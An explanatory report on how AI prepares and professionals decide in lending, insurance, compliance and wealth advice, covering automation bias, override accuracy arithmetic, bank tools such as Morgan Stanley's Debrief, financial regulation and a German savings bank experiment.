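# AI prepares, a professional decides: the copilot model in wealth management, insurance, lending and compliance

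## How the work is divided and how to tell whether the division holds

In the copilot model, artificial intelligence (AI) prepares a case and a qualified professional decides it. Banks, insurers and investment firms use it for judgements that take a lot of reading and that somebody has to answer for. Preparation covers the work before the decision, such as summarising, flagging, classifying, scoring, recommending or drafting. Decision authority is the recognised power to settle the case, together with responsibility for the result.

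Suppose a bakery asks a bank for a loan of £40,000. Software extracts turnover, debts and repayment history from the bakery's statements and tax returns. A scoring model uses those figures to estimate a 4 per cent chance of default, which is under the bank's limit, so the system recommends approval. A language model drafts a one-page summary. A loan officer then reads the summary, opens some of the documents behind it and telephones the owner. The owner mentions that a hotel that buys a third of the bread will close in the spring, and the officer declines the loan. This is an override, a professional's decision that departs from the AI's recommendation. The AI-only baseline is the result if the bank had followed the recommendation unchanged, which in this case is approval.

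Other parts of finance divide the work in much the same way.

| Field | What the AI typically prepares | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | Client profile, meeting notes, draft recommendation | An adviser decides what to recommend to the client |
| Claims | Document and coverage checks, damage estimate, proposed payment | A claims handler (in health insurance, often a doctor) decides whether to pay |
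| Credit | Extracted figures, default score, proposed approval or refusal | A loan officer decides whether to lend |
| Alert handling | Ranking of alerts, customer history, draft report | A compliance officer decides whether to close the alert or report it |

An alert is a flag that a monitoring system raises on a transaction or customer that may involve financial crime. If the suspicion stands, the firm files a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the authorities.

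### Scores, summaries and what a person can add

The bakery's file passed through two kinds of AI. A scoring model turns recorded facts into a number or category, and a bank can later compare its scores with what borrowers did. A language model turns text into other text, and its summary can omit the one fact that mattered even if every sentence is accurate. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making from Britain's data protection regulator, counts setting a driver's premium from a risk score as an automated decision about a person if nobody meaningfully intervenes. Under the same guidance, a generative AI summary of a meeting will mostly fall outside the rules because it seldom has a legal or similarly significant effect. A summary of a loan file falls somewhere between these two cases. Much of the best evidence on professionals and AI concerns scores, and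 it may not apply to summaries, because an officer can check a sentence against the document it summarises but can dispute a score only by weighing other evidence.

It also matters what other evidence the officer has. Economists of banking distinguish hard information from soft information. Hard information consists of facts that a lender can record and verify in standard form, such as income or repayment history. Soft information is difficult to codify, such as an impression from interviewing a borrower. Liberti and Petersen (2018), in *Information*, describe a continuum between the two. They point out that anyone can score a borrower's honesty from one to three, but the score is hard information only if your three means the same as mine. Hard information therefore allows one party to collect and another to decide. The person who collects soft information is often also the one who decides,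 because much of its meaning depends on the circumstances of the meeting.

Firms converted soft information into hard information long before computers. Nineteenth-century American credit bureaus gathered opinions from local merchants, lawyers and bankers and reduced them to two ratings, one for wealth and one for general credit, which distant merchants could use without meeting the customer. Each conversion lost some context. The copilot model also loses context when it condenses information, but the professional who makes the decision can still call to ask about what was left out.

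### How preparation can shape a decision

Ranking alone can determine the outcome of a case, even when an officer has formal authority over it. *Meaningful human involvement*, an ICO report on recruitment, includes a case study of a manager who receives candidates marked red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but in practice reads the green files and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards those rejections as solely automated, so a single process gives some applicants a real review and others none. Ranking would have the same effect on a queue of claims or alerts.

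The effect of framing is harder to measure. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave medical licensing questions to 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. Participants answered, read a language model's analysis, and could then revise. They changed 27.58 per cent of their answers, and accuracy rose from 45.7 to 57.5 per cent. But 2.81 per cent of all responses went from right to wrong, in some cases even though the model had the correct answer. Participants abandoned 5.6 per cent of their initially correct answers when the model was right and 10.3 per cent when it was wrong. One participant gave up a correct answer about earwax because the analysis dwelt on the possibility of undiagnosed hearing loss. The human experiment did not vary wording while holding content fixed, so it can't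 be used to determine how many of these reversals came from framing, though the participants' explanations suggest that some did.

When a summary omits something, the reader has nothing to react to. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) notes that a language model can alter, omit or add information when it summarises, and cites earlier research in which experts accepted a model's suggestions without much revision. If the summary leaves out a hotel contract mentioned in the bakery's accounts, an officer who reads only the summary has no reason to override.

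Defaults also matter, because keeping a pre-filled answer takes no effort. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), which examines how people review pre-filled AI labels, cites evidence that suggestions anchor human judgements, and do so more strongly when time is short. Ordinary software can also set a default. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) gave reviewers ten minutes per court file, and their website marked every legal requirement still open at the end as satisfied.

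### Following too much, too little, or without looking

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence should have prompted doubt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms seen in older, non-AI automation, in which people act on wrong advice or overlook problems that the system failed to flag. Expertise only partly protects against this bias. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, cites a study of 27 radiologists reading 50 mammograms. Their accuracy fell significantly when the AI's suggestion was wrong, regardless of their experience.

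The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when following it would give better results. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, early studies found that people discounted an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperformed the human alternative. In both failings, people are poor at telling good advice from bad. On 122 low-confidence questions in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants adopted the AI's suggestion 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent of the time when it was wrong.

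Nominal approval is a sign-off by a person who has not assessed the case and may never have opened the file. It differs from automation bias, in which an officer reads the file but gives the machine too much weight. The bulk denials that doctors signed at Cigna, an American health insurer, raise this problem. So did Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments. According to the EDPS, Robodebt staff were formally responsible for validating debt notices, but their targets rewarded volume and many processed the notices without proper review.

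Regulators have tried to define what makes human involvement more than a "token gesture". Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), also in draft, the person should be able to change the outcome before it takes effect, understand the system's limitations and consider the data behind the recommendation. This applies to every decision, so spot checks are not enough, and the firm should record what the person did. In November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. In European Union law, the SCHUFA case also raised the question of when a decisive score is itself the decision.

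### The accuracy test

None of these conditions shows whether the professional improves the result. For yes-or-no decisions simple arithmetic does:

*The pair's accuracy = the AI's accuracy + the share of all files where an override corrects the AI − the share of all files where an override spoils a correct answer.*

When a recommendation answers a yes-or-no question, overriding it either corrects an error or introduces one. Overrides therefore improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right.

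If the AI is right on 900 of 1,000 files and the professional never overrides it, the pair is right on 900. If the professional overrides it on 50 files and is right on 30 of them, the pair gains 30 files, loses 20 and ends at 910. If the professional instead overrides it on 200 files chosen at random, the AI will have been right on about 180 of them and wrong on about 20, so the pair falls to about 740.

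The random case also shows how much skill useful overrides require. A blind override of this AI is right one time in ten. The professional who reached 910 correct files overrode 30 of the 100 wrong recommendations and only 20 of the 900 right ones. That means overriding the AI's errors at more than thirteen times the rate of its correct answers, and anything below nine times would have lowered accuracy. Helpful overrides become harder as the AI improves, even if the professional's skill stays the same. If the AI were right on 980 files, the professional would have to override its errors at forty-nine times the rate of its correct answers just to break even.

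The test is a simple case of a decomposition in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024). The paper divides loss into the part that would result from carrying out the algorithm's recommendations directly and the part that people add or avoid by deviating from them. Its version also allows for cases where the algorithm gives no recommendation and the person decides alone.

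Data from Worledge and colleagues' experiment can be used to apply the test to real people. A language model read debt-collection files, recommended "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" on each legal requirement and cited the passages it relied on. Sixty-six law students reviewed the files, some with the assistant and some without. Unaided students were right 85 per cent of the time on whether the creditor had substantiated the debtor's address, compared with 89 per cent for the assistant alone and 92 per cent for students with the assistant, so overrides added a net three points. The figures were 90, 93 and 91 per cent on whether the request for judgment matched the original complaint, so overrides there lowered accuracy by about two points. Students with the assistant were more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, by one to three points, but this advantage was not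 statistically significant, and the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that they outperformed unaided students.

Firms tend to cite the comparison between AI-assisted and unaided staff, which can make the arrangement look better than it is. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) analysed how 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two language models. Assistance raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points. Yet they gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, and those paired with the stronger model, GPT-4o, did worse than GPT-4o alone. It seems common for assisted people to fall short in this way. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review of 53 articles that measured the person, the algorithm and the two together, and the assisted person did best in only 16.

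### Why the override rate proves little

Overrides are easy to count, but the count does not show whether oversight improved the results. In the example, 50 overrides could have left the pair with anywhere from 850 correct files, if all were mistaken, to 950, if all were right. An external audit found that Spanish police followed VioGén, a tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in 95 per cent of cases, the same rate of agreement as in the example. The EDPS observes that such agreement may reflect trust in the tool but does not show whether officers were exercising their own judgement.

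Low override rates can have causes unrelated to the quality of the advice. Advisers in Poland's employment service could change an algorithm's classification of job seekers, but they had heavy workloads and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. Higher rates are no more reassuring. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that judges followed one risk tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time, and that in another study some judges outperformed the algorithm. It also cites sentencing research in which race, age and marital status predicted when judges departed from the advice. Some overrides may therefore reflect prejudice rather than new information, such as the officer's news of a hotel in the bakery case.

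A very short review can show that nobody assessed the file, although a long one does not show that the assessment was good. At the Los Angeles court that Worledge and colleagues studied, attorneys spend about four minutes on a case, checking over a dozen requirements in files that average about 55 pages. Trained research assistants needed 14.1 minutes. In a sample of 92 requests for judgment, the court had rejected none on the requirements in the audit, although six had defects serious enough to bar judgment. Those reviews were manual, so hurried approval also happens without AI. Faster review can also be more accurate. Students using the AI assistant spent 25.9 per cent less time per requirement and made fewer mistakes, probably because citations took them straight to the relevant page.

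Independence matters because a second opinion drawn from the same evidence adds little. Kong and colleagues model this as overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already holds. A person who ignores the overlap counts the shared evidence twice. In the model, someone who has all of the AI's evidence plus an equal amount of other evidence, and who is right 84 per cent of the time alone, falls to about 83 per cent after adding the AI's verdict at full weight. When overlap is high, a more capable AI can reduce accuracy further, because there is more evidence to count twice.

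Seeing the AI's recommendation also makes a professional's judgment less independent. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) compared assisted and unaided people on three tasks. Assisted people did better by 6.3 to 24.7 percentage points on the items the AI had right, but worse than unaided people on all 23 items it had wrong. They still did better overall because the AI was usually right. A firm can limit the damage by recording the professional's view before revealing the AI's, which the EDPS suggests auditors consider. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) goes further by having a person and an AI judge separately, with a second person breaking any tie. Across ten datasets this was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, mainly because independent tiebreakers tended to confirm correct AI answers that people resisted when they saw them as advice. This method requires a second reviewer on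 every disputed file.

The test needs outcomes, which are often unknown in finance. A bank learns whether the borrowers it accepted repay, but not whether those it refused would have. Worledge and colleagues dealt with a similar gap by having three people annotate each file independently and taking the majority answer, and a firm could do the same with a sample of past decisions. It would also have to decide what each kind of error costs, as McLaughlin and Spiess do in their model. If one bad loan costs as much as refusing ten good ones, an officer who blocks five approvals, only one of them correctly, lowers the pair's accuracy but saves the bank money.

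## What wealth managers let AI prepare, and what regulators require of the adviser

Financial advisers have mostly used AI for the paperwork around client meetings. Morgan Stanley, an American bank with about 15,000 financial advisers, has two tools for this. The Assistant, fully rolled out in September 2023, is a chatbot that answers advisers' questions from the firm's own documents. Debrief, which followed in June 2024, takes notes in client meetings and drafts the follow-up email. Both run on language models from OpenAI and give the adviser text to check rather than a score.

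### A client meeting from preparation to record

Suppose a retired teacher has $200,000 in an annuity, a savings contract with an insurer, and the contract matures in October. She and her adviser arrange a video call to discuss what to do with the money.

Before the call, the adviser asks the Assistant for the firm's view on reinvesting at current interest rates. The tool draws on about 100,000 documents, according to OpenAI's undated customer story *Morgan Stanley uses AI evals to shape the future of financial services*. In CDO Magazine's *98% of Morgan Stanley Wealth Management Advisors Use Its AI Chatbot* (2025), Atul Dalmia, the wealth unit's chief analytics officer, says the firm relies mostly on internal material and labels it so that staff can trace an answer to its source. The adviser should check that source, because an answer can accurately reflect a research note that predates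 the last change in rates or concerns a different type of account.

A second tool writes commentary on the teacher's own portfolio. BlackRock's *Aladdin Wealth™ Launches AI-Enabled Commentary Tool for Wealth Advisors* (2025) describes software that combines risk analytics, the firm's market outlook and the client's holdings and preferences, then selects what seems most relevant from hundreds of data points. Morgan Stanley was the first to adopt it. The adviser has to check that the holdings are complete, since savings at another bank may not appear. The adviser also has to look at some of the figures left out of the commentary, because the call will probably focus on the ones it highlights.

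During the call, if the teacher consents, Debrief turns the recording into notes and a list of action items. She mentions that she may lend her daughter $80,000 for a house in the spring. Debrief could write "will" instead of "may", get the amount wrong or leave out the loan. The adviser can catch these errors, but only by checking the notes against the recording or against memory, which fades quickly over a day of meetings. In July 2025 Morgan Stanley extended Debrief to mobile phones and to other wealth staff, according to InvestmentNews' *Wirehouse rolls out AI tools throughout its wealth management division*. A colleague who missed the call can tidy the notes but cannot tell that the loan is missing.

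*AI @ Morgan Stanley Debrief* (2025), an award profile by the research firm Celent that credits Morgan Stanley as its source, describes the next stage, the follow-up email, in five steps. The adviser opens a link to the notes, reviews and edits the notes and draft email "if needed", clicks to create tasks, clicks to prepare the email, and sends it. In Dalmia's firmer account, advisers validate Debrief's output before it goes to a client. Morgan Stanley (2024) also tells users to always verify what its AI tools produce. None of these sources shows that advisers actually check the output, and someone could click through the five steps in under a minute. But the teacher also reads the email and can write back if it misstates the loan.

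Debrief leaves the investment recommendation to the adviser, but other software is getting closer to making recommendations. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps. In InvestmentNews' *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (2026), Koren Maranca, who heads AI for Morgan Stanley's wealth business, says the coming generation of agents will "push reminders or recommendations" to advisers about their clients. Maranca said that people would keep oversight at all times and that agents would have no autonomy over portfolio decisions. At UBS, a Swiss bank, agents already send advisers thousands of alerts a day, including notices that an annuity is about to mature, and can execute trades and transfers once an adviser approves.

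For the teacher, such an alert would probably propose reinvesting the $200,000. The maturity date is hard information that software can easily act on, but whether $80,000 should stay in cash depends on a remark about her daughter. The adviser therefore has to check the proposal against what the client said and ask which alternatives the alert left out, such as paying off a debt. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report on AI for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), distinguishes systems that recommend while a person decides from systems that prepare an action for a person to authorise. UBS's arrangement does both, and approval is very easy because the trade is already prepared.

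Finally, Debrief saves a note to Salesforce, where the firm keeps its client histories. Morgan Stanley's announcement mentions the adviser's discretion over the email but not over the note. OpenAI describes the notes as passing into client records automatically, although it adds that advisers review outputs before finalising them. The sequence is clearer at Merrill, the wealth manager owned by Bank of America, where the adviser reviews and edits the notes before saving them to the client's record, according to Financial Planning's *Bank of America gives Merrill Lynch an AI makeover*.

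The note deserves at least as much care as the email, because the client may never see it and software will reuse it. Merrill's preparation tool summarises earlier meeting notes along with the client's finances and interests, and suggests talking points and next actions. If the note says "will lend" in June, a summary in December can present that as an established fact to a reader who has forgotten the conversation.

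### Heavy use and no error rate

Morgan Stanley's best-known usage figure, 98 per cent, has meant different things at different times. In June 2024 it was the share of adviser teams that had adopted the Assistant. In October 2025 Dalmia gave it as the share of individual advisers who actively use the tool. OpenAI reports that over 98 per cent of teams use it actively and, elsewhere on the same page, that nearly all teams use such tools daily. A team might count as a user when only one member opens the chatbot, so the team figures are not equivalent to Dalmia's figure for individual advisers. According to Celent's profile, all 15,000 advisers have access to Debrief, but that figure does not show how many use it.

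The firm's claims about time are more specific. Celent reports an average saving of 30 minutes per one-hour meeting. Merrill's savings seem larger. One manager there estimated that writing up a meeting and handling follow-up tasks takes at least four hours without the tools, and an adviser said preparation had fallen from 45 minutes to a few minutes. Bank of America (2026) announced the tools' full rollout in March, and about 15,000 employees were to have access in the first phase.

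Some of the time saved was time other people spent reading the notes. The Merrill adviser recalled passing them to a junior partner, who passed them to an assistant to look through and assign tasks. The adviser now does this in two minutes with a couple of clicks, and finds the result more reliable. That may well be right, since handing notes from person to person also introduces errors, but the old process gave two more people a chance to ask about something odd.

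How firms use the time AI saves also affects checking. In *Morgan Stanley's Vince Lumia*, Shaw (2026) reported that Lumia, the head of client segments in the bank's wealth division, thinks AI may let advisers triple their client loads. An adviser who meets each of 150 clients for an hour twice a year spends 300 hours in meetings. With 450 clients, that would rise to 900 hours. Saving half an hour on each of the original 300 meetings would free 150 hours, a quarter of the extra 600 needed. The other 450 hours would have to come from preparation, shorter or less frequent meetings, or the time spent checking.

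Whether advisers can safely check less depends on how often the drafts are wrong, and there is little public data on that. OpenAI says that advisers and engineers graded summaries for accuracy and coherence, and that a set of sample questions ran every day to detect new weaknesses. For Debrief, the team built test data from various types of meeting to see whether the model captured the important action items without introducing errors. OpenAI gives no scores from these tests. Dalmia said that the firm collects advisers' feedback on the output's accuracy, but gave no number. Celent's profile and the firm's own announcement also don't include an error rate for the notes or a figure for how often advisers correct them.

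A correction rate alone would not show how many errors advisers miss. Suppose a firm compares the recordings of 200 meetings with the AI's drafts and the versions the advisers approved. The drafts contain 60 errors that could affect advice, and the advisers fixed 45 of them, or three-quarters, and missed 15. The same advisers might have edited 120 of the drafts, mostly for tone, and a firm that counted only edits would think the review was thorough. A firm can make this comparison later only if it keeps both the recordings and the original drafts.

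### Where advisers and clients say they draw the line

Error rates are not available, but the industry has produced a good deal of survey evidence on what people would like or tolerate. Most of it comes from companies with a commercial interest in the subject.

Advisers are much more comfortable with AI doing administration than moving money. The consultancy the lang cat surveyed 178 UK advisers in April 2026, according to *62% of UK advisers comfortable with AI in platforms* from GBST, which sells wealth management software with agentic AI built in. In an August release with more of the results, GBST (2026) reported that 80 per cent were comfortable with an agent collating data for annual reviews, and 76 per cent with one running identity and money-laundering checks. Fewer were comfortable with an agent switching and rebalancing a client's investments (53 per cent) or handling pension transfers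 (43 per cent). On pension transfers, 29 per cent were neutral and 29 per cent uncomfortable.

Even for pension transfers, more of these advisers were comfortable than opposed, so they were less resistant than summaries of such surveys usually suggest. But with 178 respondents, a figure of 43 per cent would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, even if the sample were random. Nearly a third could not describe what agentic AI does, and some of the rest may have been thinking of quite different products. One adviser worried that "a computer will just push through regardless" where a person would notice something wrong. Another described growing used to the technology until it was hard to imagine working without it, and automation bias might develop in the same way.

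US advisers were more emphatic, though the question they were asked was more leading. In a FUSE Research Network survey of 301 US advisers for Advisor360, another software vendor, 93 per cent agreed that they wanted to "remain in control of final decisions and advice" when using AI, according to InvestmentNews' *Advisors warm to AI, but still have trust issues* (2026). Few professionals would be likely to disagree, so the advisers' reported use of AI is more informative. Thirty-one per cent used it to generate and send meeting summaries, 28 per cent to update client records and 26 per cent to prepare for meetings. Connect Money's *Advisors Embrace AI as a Co‑Pilot but Refuse to Hand Over Wheel* adds that 14 per cent used it to help find investment opportunities. Only 3 per cent said they trusted AI-generated recommendations.

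How much control the same advisers wanted depended on the task. Most would let AI schedule meetings or send routine messages without prior review, but they were warier of letting it send meeting summaries straight to clients. They seem right to worry more about summaries, since much of the later advice can rest on them. Thirty-nine per cent wanted proof that peers had tested a tool before they let it work unsupervised, and 34 per cent wanted their compliance team's explicit approval. Many can apparently imagine eventually giving up review. Thirty per cent avoided mentioning AI to clients at all.

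Clients also use AI themselves. For HSBC's *The Trust Threshold* (2026), the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,993 people with at least $100,000 to invest, across ten markets, and 73 per cent used AI for finance and investment. When asked what most influenced their last investment decision, 37 per cent named financial professionals and institutions and 12 per cent named AI. Twenty-nine per cent included spotting mistakes in AI-generated data in what they value most from an adviser. The result suits HSBC, which sells advice and is equipping its own advisers with AI. The Next Web's *AI loses out to human wealth managers when the money actually moves* points out that the sample leans towards Asia and the Gulf.

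People with less money may see this differently. In research for the Mills Review, one in five UK adults was open to AI making decisions for them, and about 26 per cent trusted general-purpose chatbots for financial advice, often without realising that formal routes to redress would not apply. Only 9 per cent of UK consumers use traditional advice, so for most consumers the alternative to a chatbot is no adviser.

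The surveys cannot show whether advisers catch the mistakes clients expect them to catch. A German savings bank's test of bankers who had the final say over AI investment advice helps to show that someone can want the final say and still use it badly.

### What the adviser and the firm owe the client

In the main financial centres, the law holds the firm, and usually the adviser too, responsible for a recommendation that software drafted. The rules differ more in what they require the adviser to check.

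In the United States, a professional's duty depends on whether they are acting as a broker or an investment adviser. A broker who recommends an investment must follow Regulation Best Interest, a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule. The broker must use reasonable diligence, care and skill to understand the recommendation's risks, rewards and costs, and must have a reasonable basis for believing that it is in the particular customer's best interest. Someone acting as an investment adviser owes a fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, which consists of duties of care and loyalty and applies throughout the relationship. Large firms such as Merrill are registered as both brokers and investment advisers.

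Neither standard has an exception for advice that a machine prepared. If the teacher's adviser approves the reinvestment without considering the loan to her daughter, the adviser lacks a reasonable basis for recommending the product to her, even if the product is sound. In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in predictive analytics and similar technology, which might, for instance, steer clients towards products that pay the firm more. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025, so such conflicts remain subject to the general duties.

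Rule 3110 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees American brokers, requires firms to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance. In June 2024, FINRA reminded firms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. Written material that goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days generally needs a senior supervisor's approval before use. A follow-up email to one client counts as correspondence, which the firm must supervise but need not approve in advance. The adviser is therefore the only person certain to read most of Debrief's drafts before the client does.

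InvestmentNews noted that FINRA's annual oversight report of December 2025 listed summarising information among its members' most common uses of AI. The report also mentioned tailoring products and services to customers' preferences, which comes much closer to a recommendation. Brokers must keep the business messages they send, but *Compliance Insights for Broker-Dealers in the Age of AI* (Saurack, July 2026) lists among the open questions whether they must also keep the prompts and outputs behind those messages. If firms keep only the final email, neither they nor a regulator can tell what the adviser changed.

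British rules focus on the personal recommendation, which is advice presented as suitable for a particular person or based on that person's circumstances. Before making one, a firm must find out about the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation and objectives, including how much loss the client could bear, and it must normally give a retail client a written report explaining why the advice is suitable. Under the FCA's rules, a firm that advises through an automated or semi-automated system remains fully responsible for assessing suitability. The ICO's draft guidance on automated decisions will mostly not cover an AI meeting note, but if a suitability report relies on the note, any error in the note carries into the assessment.

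Two broader regimes also apply. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers Regime makes named executives accountable for their parts of the business. The Mills Review concluded in July 2026 that this framework remains sound, and reported that no firm had asked for the accountability model to change. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) makes seven recommendations for the regulator's board to consider. One is to monitor the move towards autonomous systems and adapt the rules to it. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expected clarification of how the two regimes apply to autonomous AI, and a publication on good and poor practice later in 2026.

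Such a document would fill a gap in British rules, which define a suitable recommendation but give advisers much less guidance on how to review a draft of one. Mills writes that as staff move from doing the work to approving it, firms will need "a clearer account of what human oversight actually involves".

In November 2024, Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) issued a circular that treats using generative AI language models to give clients investment recommendations, advice or research as high-risk. A firm that uses them this way must have a person check the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the user, because the models can state falsehoods fluently. The firm must also validate and monitor the model, and test whether its answers hold up when the wording of a prompt changes. This test can expose an unstable answer that a reviewer who sees only one version would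 accept.

Checking a draft for factual accuracy is only part of the adviser's job. A draft for the teacher could state the annuity's value, interest rates and fees correctly and still recommend tying up the $80,000 she may need in the spring. The SFC's general code of conduct requires a recommendation to be reasonably suitable for the client, given all the circumstances the firm knows of or should have discovered through due diligence.

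## A German savings bank gives its bankers the final say over AI investment advice

Advisers want the final say over AI-prepared advice, and conduct rules hold them responsible for it, but neither fact shows that their involvement improves the advice. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes two linked experiments that tested whether it does, run in 2021 at one of Germany's largest savings banks. In the first, bankers judged personal loans with the help of an AI's risk rating. In the second, the bank's customers decided whether to invest in some of those loans, and the researchers varied whom they named as the source of the advice. The bankers did not measurably improve on the AI, but customers followed the advice more often when they knew a banker was involved.

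### Twenty-seven bankers and one neural network

The bank was considering personal loans as a new investment for its customers. The researchers trained a neural network to predict default, using about a million past loans with known outcomes from a peer-to-peer lending platform. This scoring model used the loan's amount, term, interest rate, monthly instalment and purpose, and the borrower's income and occupation. On loans held back from training, it was right 73 per cent of the time.

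The network's estimate of the chance of default determined a risk rating and a recommendation. The rating used the bank's seven-step scale, which runs from "extremely low" (under 10 per cent) to "extremely high" (90 per cent or more). The recommendation was to invest if investing had a higher expected payoff than keeping the money.

In September 2021, each of 27 experienced bankers from two branches judged ten loans drawn at random from a set of 24. They gave a risk rating and a recommendation for each loan, saw the AI's rating, and then gave both again. The researchers withheld the AI's recommendation so that bankers would not simply copy it. They paid each banker €10 for a correct answer on a randomly chosen loan from each round. An answer was correct if it favoured a loan that the borrower repaid or opposed one that defaulted.

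After the bankers saw the AI's rating, the share of their recommendations that matched the AI's rose from 58.5 to 70 per cent, and the average gap between their risk ratings and the AI's fell from 1.4 steps to 0.9. The bankers' final recommendations were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI-only baseline, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23).

In the accuracy test, about 81 of the 270 final recommendations differed from the AI's. These overrides lowered accuracy by a net 3 points, or about eight recommendations, so roughly 45 per cent of the overrides were right, slightly under the half needed to break even.

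An experiment with 27 bankers is too small to establish Yang and colleagues' conclusion that giving a banker the final say "does not compromise the quality of the advice". A 95 per cent confidence interval calculated from the p-value would run from about 8 points worse than the AI to 2 points better. A large improvement is therefore unlikely, but there could be a loss big enough to matter to a bank. Yang and colleagues caution that the result depends on this AI's performance and on the 24 loans they picked.

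The bankers also had very little to add, because they saw the same seven facts as the network and, unlike the loan officer in the bakery example, could not call the borrower. The result therefore provides little evidence about advisers who know things the software does not.

Some of the disagreement may also have arisen because the bankers saw a risk band instead of the exact probability of default that the network used. Under the experiment's payoff rules, a three-year loan at 10.99 per cent interest is worth making only if the chance of default is below about 27 per cent. The bank's "low risk" band runs from 20 to 40 per cent, so it includes both loans to accept and loans to refuse at that rate. Bankers would probably agree with the network more often if the bank showed them its recommendation or the probability, though some of that agreement might be automation bias.

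### The same advice under different names

In October and November 2021, research assistants approached customers visiting the two branches. After the researchers excluded seven who gave the same answer throughout, 130 remained. Each customer considered the same ten loans, with €100 to invest or keep for each, and decided once without advice and once with it. A lottery paid some of them according to one of their decisions.

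The researchers randomly assigned customers to three groups. One group of 45 received the AI's own rating and recommendation. Another 42 received the bankers' advice and learned that a bank manager had worked with an AI and made the final decision. The remaining 43 received the same advice but learned only about the manager. No group received advice that bankers had produced without AI, so the experiment cannot show whether customers would do better or worse with a traditional adviser.

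For each loan, the researchers used the most common final advice among about eleven bankers. Customers heard that it came from one manager. The bank had insisted on identical advice within each group, and the most common answer is also the one a customer would be most likely to get from a randomly chosen banker. But pooling the bankers' answers filters out individual mistakes, so advice from a single banker would be more erratic.

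The bankers and the AI were each right about seven of these ten loans. They disagreed on two renovation loans, both of which were repaid. The bankers advised against one for €5,000, which the AI supported, and backed one for €30,000, which the AI opposed. An investor who funded all ten loans without advice would also have been right seven times.

For four of the ten loans, the banker working with AI and the AI alone gave identical ratings and recommendations. Customers' final decisions on those loans matched the advice 79.2 per cent of the time when it came from the banker working with AI, and 68.3 per cent when it came from the AI alone. Yang and colleagues' main regression, which uses all ten loans and adjusts for differences between customers, estimates the difference at 15.5 percentage points. Customers who heard only about the banker followed the advice about 5 percentage points more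 often than those who also heard about the AI, but this difference was not statistically significant. If customers had been responding to the combined expertise of the banker and the AI, those who heard about both should have followed the advice more often.

The estimated effect was larger on riskier investments, at 21.3 points on loans with an advised risk above "moderate" and a statistically insignificant 9.4 points on the rest. This is weak evidence that the effect differs with risk, because the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of about 9 points by a rough calculation.

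The regression gives every combination of loan and advice its own baseline, so the comparison between the two groups rests on the four loans for which both received the same advice. That advice was right each time. It favoured two low-risk loans, which were repaid, and opposed two high-risk loans, one to a lorry driver at 21.99 per cent and one to a self-employed borrower at 15.41 per cent, which both defaulted. The finding about risk therefore means that more customers heeded a correct warning when a banker was involved. It does not show that a banker's involvement could persuade customers to invest in a risky loan.

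Yang and colleagues report that final payoffs were 44.92 per cent higher in the group advised by a banker with AI than in the AI group, but this does not mean that customers had 45 per cent more money. The figure comes from a regression on the logarithm of the payoff plus one, and a customer who invested in a defaulting loan received nothing. On that scale, going from €0 to €100 counts as a hundredfold increase, so a few customers who avoided a total loss can produce a very large percentage. Applying the estimated effects to the payoffs on the four loans gives a gain of about €12 for each €100 at stake.

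That gain is still substantial, but it is measured against customers who received advice from an AI. Across all three groups and all ten loans, the average potential payoff fell from €115.15 before customers received any advice to €110.82 afterwards. One likely reason is that both sources warned against a loan that would have turned €100 into €231.

Both banker groups, but not the AI group, also read that the manager's commission was designed to keep the advice in participants' financial interest and that the manager had no incentive to mislead them. Some of the 15.5 points may have come from this assurance, which most banks could not give without qualification.

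### Why people followed the banker

Yang and colleagues ran a second experiment online in the summer of 2024, partly to deal with this problem. They recruited 100 German speakers and analysed the answers of 87. Everyone considered the same ten loans, received the bankers' advice and heard that it was right about 70 per cent of the time. The researchers told one group that the advice came from an AI and the other that it came from a bank adviser who had used one. This time they made no promise about commissions.

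People followed the advice 71 per cent of the time in the banker group and 65 per cent in the AI group. After adjustment for differences between participants, the effect was 7.1 percentage points and statistically significant. That is less than half the estimate from the branches, but the samples are so small that the two estimates are statistically compatible. The missing promise may explain part of the drop, and so may the online setting, where participants have no relationship with the bank.

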